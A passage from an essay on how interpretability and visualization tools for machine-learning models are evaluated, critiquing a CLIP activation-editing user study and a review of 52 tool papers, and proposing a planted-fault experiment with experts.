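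These shifts may not be due to the sliders. Inspection always came first, so by the time participants could change activations, they had also had longer to study the images and get used to the tool. The text-overlay task always came before the gender task, so practice may also explain why the gender task took fewer attempts. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Giving half the participants the sliders from the start would have helped separate the effect of the sliders from that of practice.

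The faults were also easy to see, because the tool displayed the correct label next to each image and the misleading words were visible in the photograph. One participant guessed during the inspection stage that CLIP was reading the text. Another questioned whether the method would help with problems that people couldn't work out on their own. The correction rate was perfect on both tasks, so the study can't show whether the tool would help with harder ones.

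The tool listed the top-k features, ranked by how much they contributed to the wrong prediction. Seven participants tried switching off suspicious features, while only two tried strengthening useful ones. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the ranking encouraged this. An easy way to test that would be to add a second list of the features that most supported the correct answer.

Correcting one prediction also doesn't correct the whole model. Switching off a feature that responds to text might fix a photograph of a banana but prevent CLIP from recognising a road sign. Three participants worried more generally that a change might not work on other images, and one suggested showing a score for its effect on the whole model. A stratified sample of images with and without text would provide such a score with little extra work. ConceptExtract did measure the effect of a correction on whole models,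 and found that two networks became better at detecting obstacles after being retrained with artificial shadows.

### Why success stories are weak evidence

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined how researchers evaluate visualization tools for machine learning. They chose 52 papers that presented an interactive tool and explained how people could use it to change a model or its data. The papers on ActiVis and Summit were among them.

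| What the paper reported | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study or example analysis | 52 |
| Users' opinions or ratings | 34 |
| A change that someone actually made to a model or its data | 27 |
| A change of this kind made by an expert | 15 |
| The effect of a change on the model or its development | 19 |
| Measurements of how well users performed | 8 |

All the papers described how their tools could lead to changes, but only 19 reported what a change achieved. Many also used familiar data sets such as ImageNet and MNIST, where researchers may have known in advance what patterns to expect. In some studies, researchers consulted the same few experts when designing and evaluating the tool. The review covers papers up to 2022, so its counts may not apply to newer tools for language models.

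Subramonyam and Hullman call a successful case study an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help at least once but not that it usually does. They add that researchers rarely report how much searching it took to find one. Judging a unit from its strongest activating examples has the same problem. If a tool reveals something useful in one case in ten, a team that tries 20 cases has an 88% chance of finding at least one success to publish.

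Case studies are reasonable as long as papers don't present them as proof that a tool improves models. They can show designers what is possible and where users get stuck. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that much of this research is exploratory, and that it may be too early to expect results that generalize. Designers could also argue that large trials are impractical because few people have the necessary expertise, and even a short session takes up their time. Huang and colleagues find that most existing interfaces to model internals are for expert auditors.

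The scarcity of experts justifies running small studies, but it doesn't justify leaving out a comparison. The CLIP study's eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. Recruiting more people would narrow that range, and they may not always need to be experts. Experts did no better than lay people in the matching task with example images. But lay people can't replace experts when the task requires knowledge of how a model works.

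Another way is to have each expert investigate more faults. Suppose researchers plant a different fault in each of ten models and ask eight experts to find them. For each expert, the tool shows the strongest examples for five randomly chosen models and examples from every band of activation strength for the other five. If each search takes 20 minutes, about the time per task in the CLIP study, the 80 searches would take about 27 hours of experts' time. Searches by the same person aren't fully independent, but differences in skill matter much less because each expert works with both sampling methods. The faults would have to be undetectable from any single input, and the experts would need to know that some models might have no fault, or they could score well by reporting the first odd pattern they saw.
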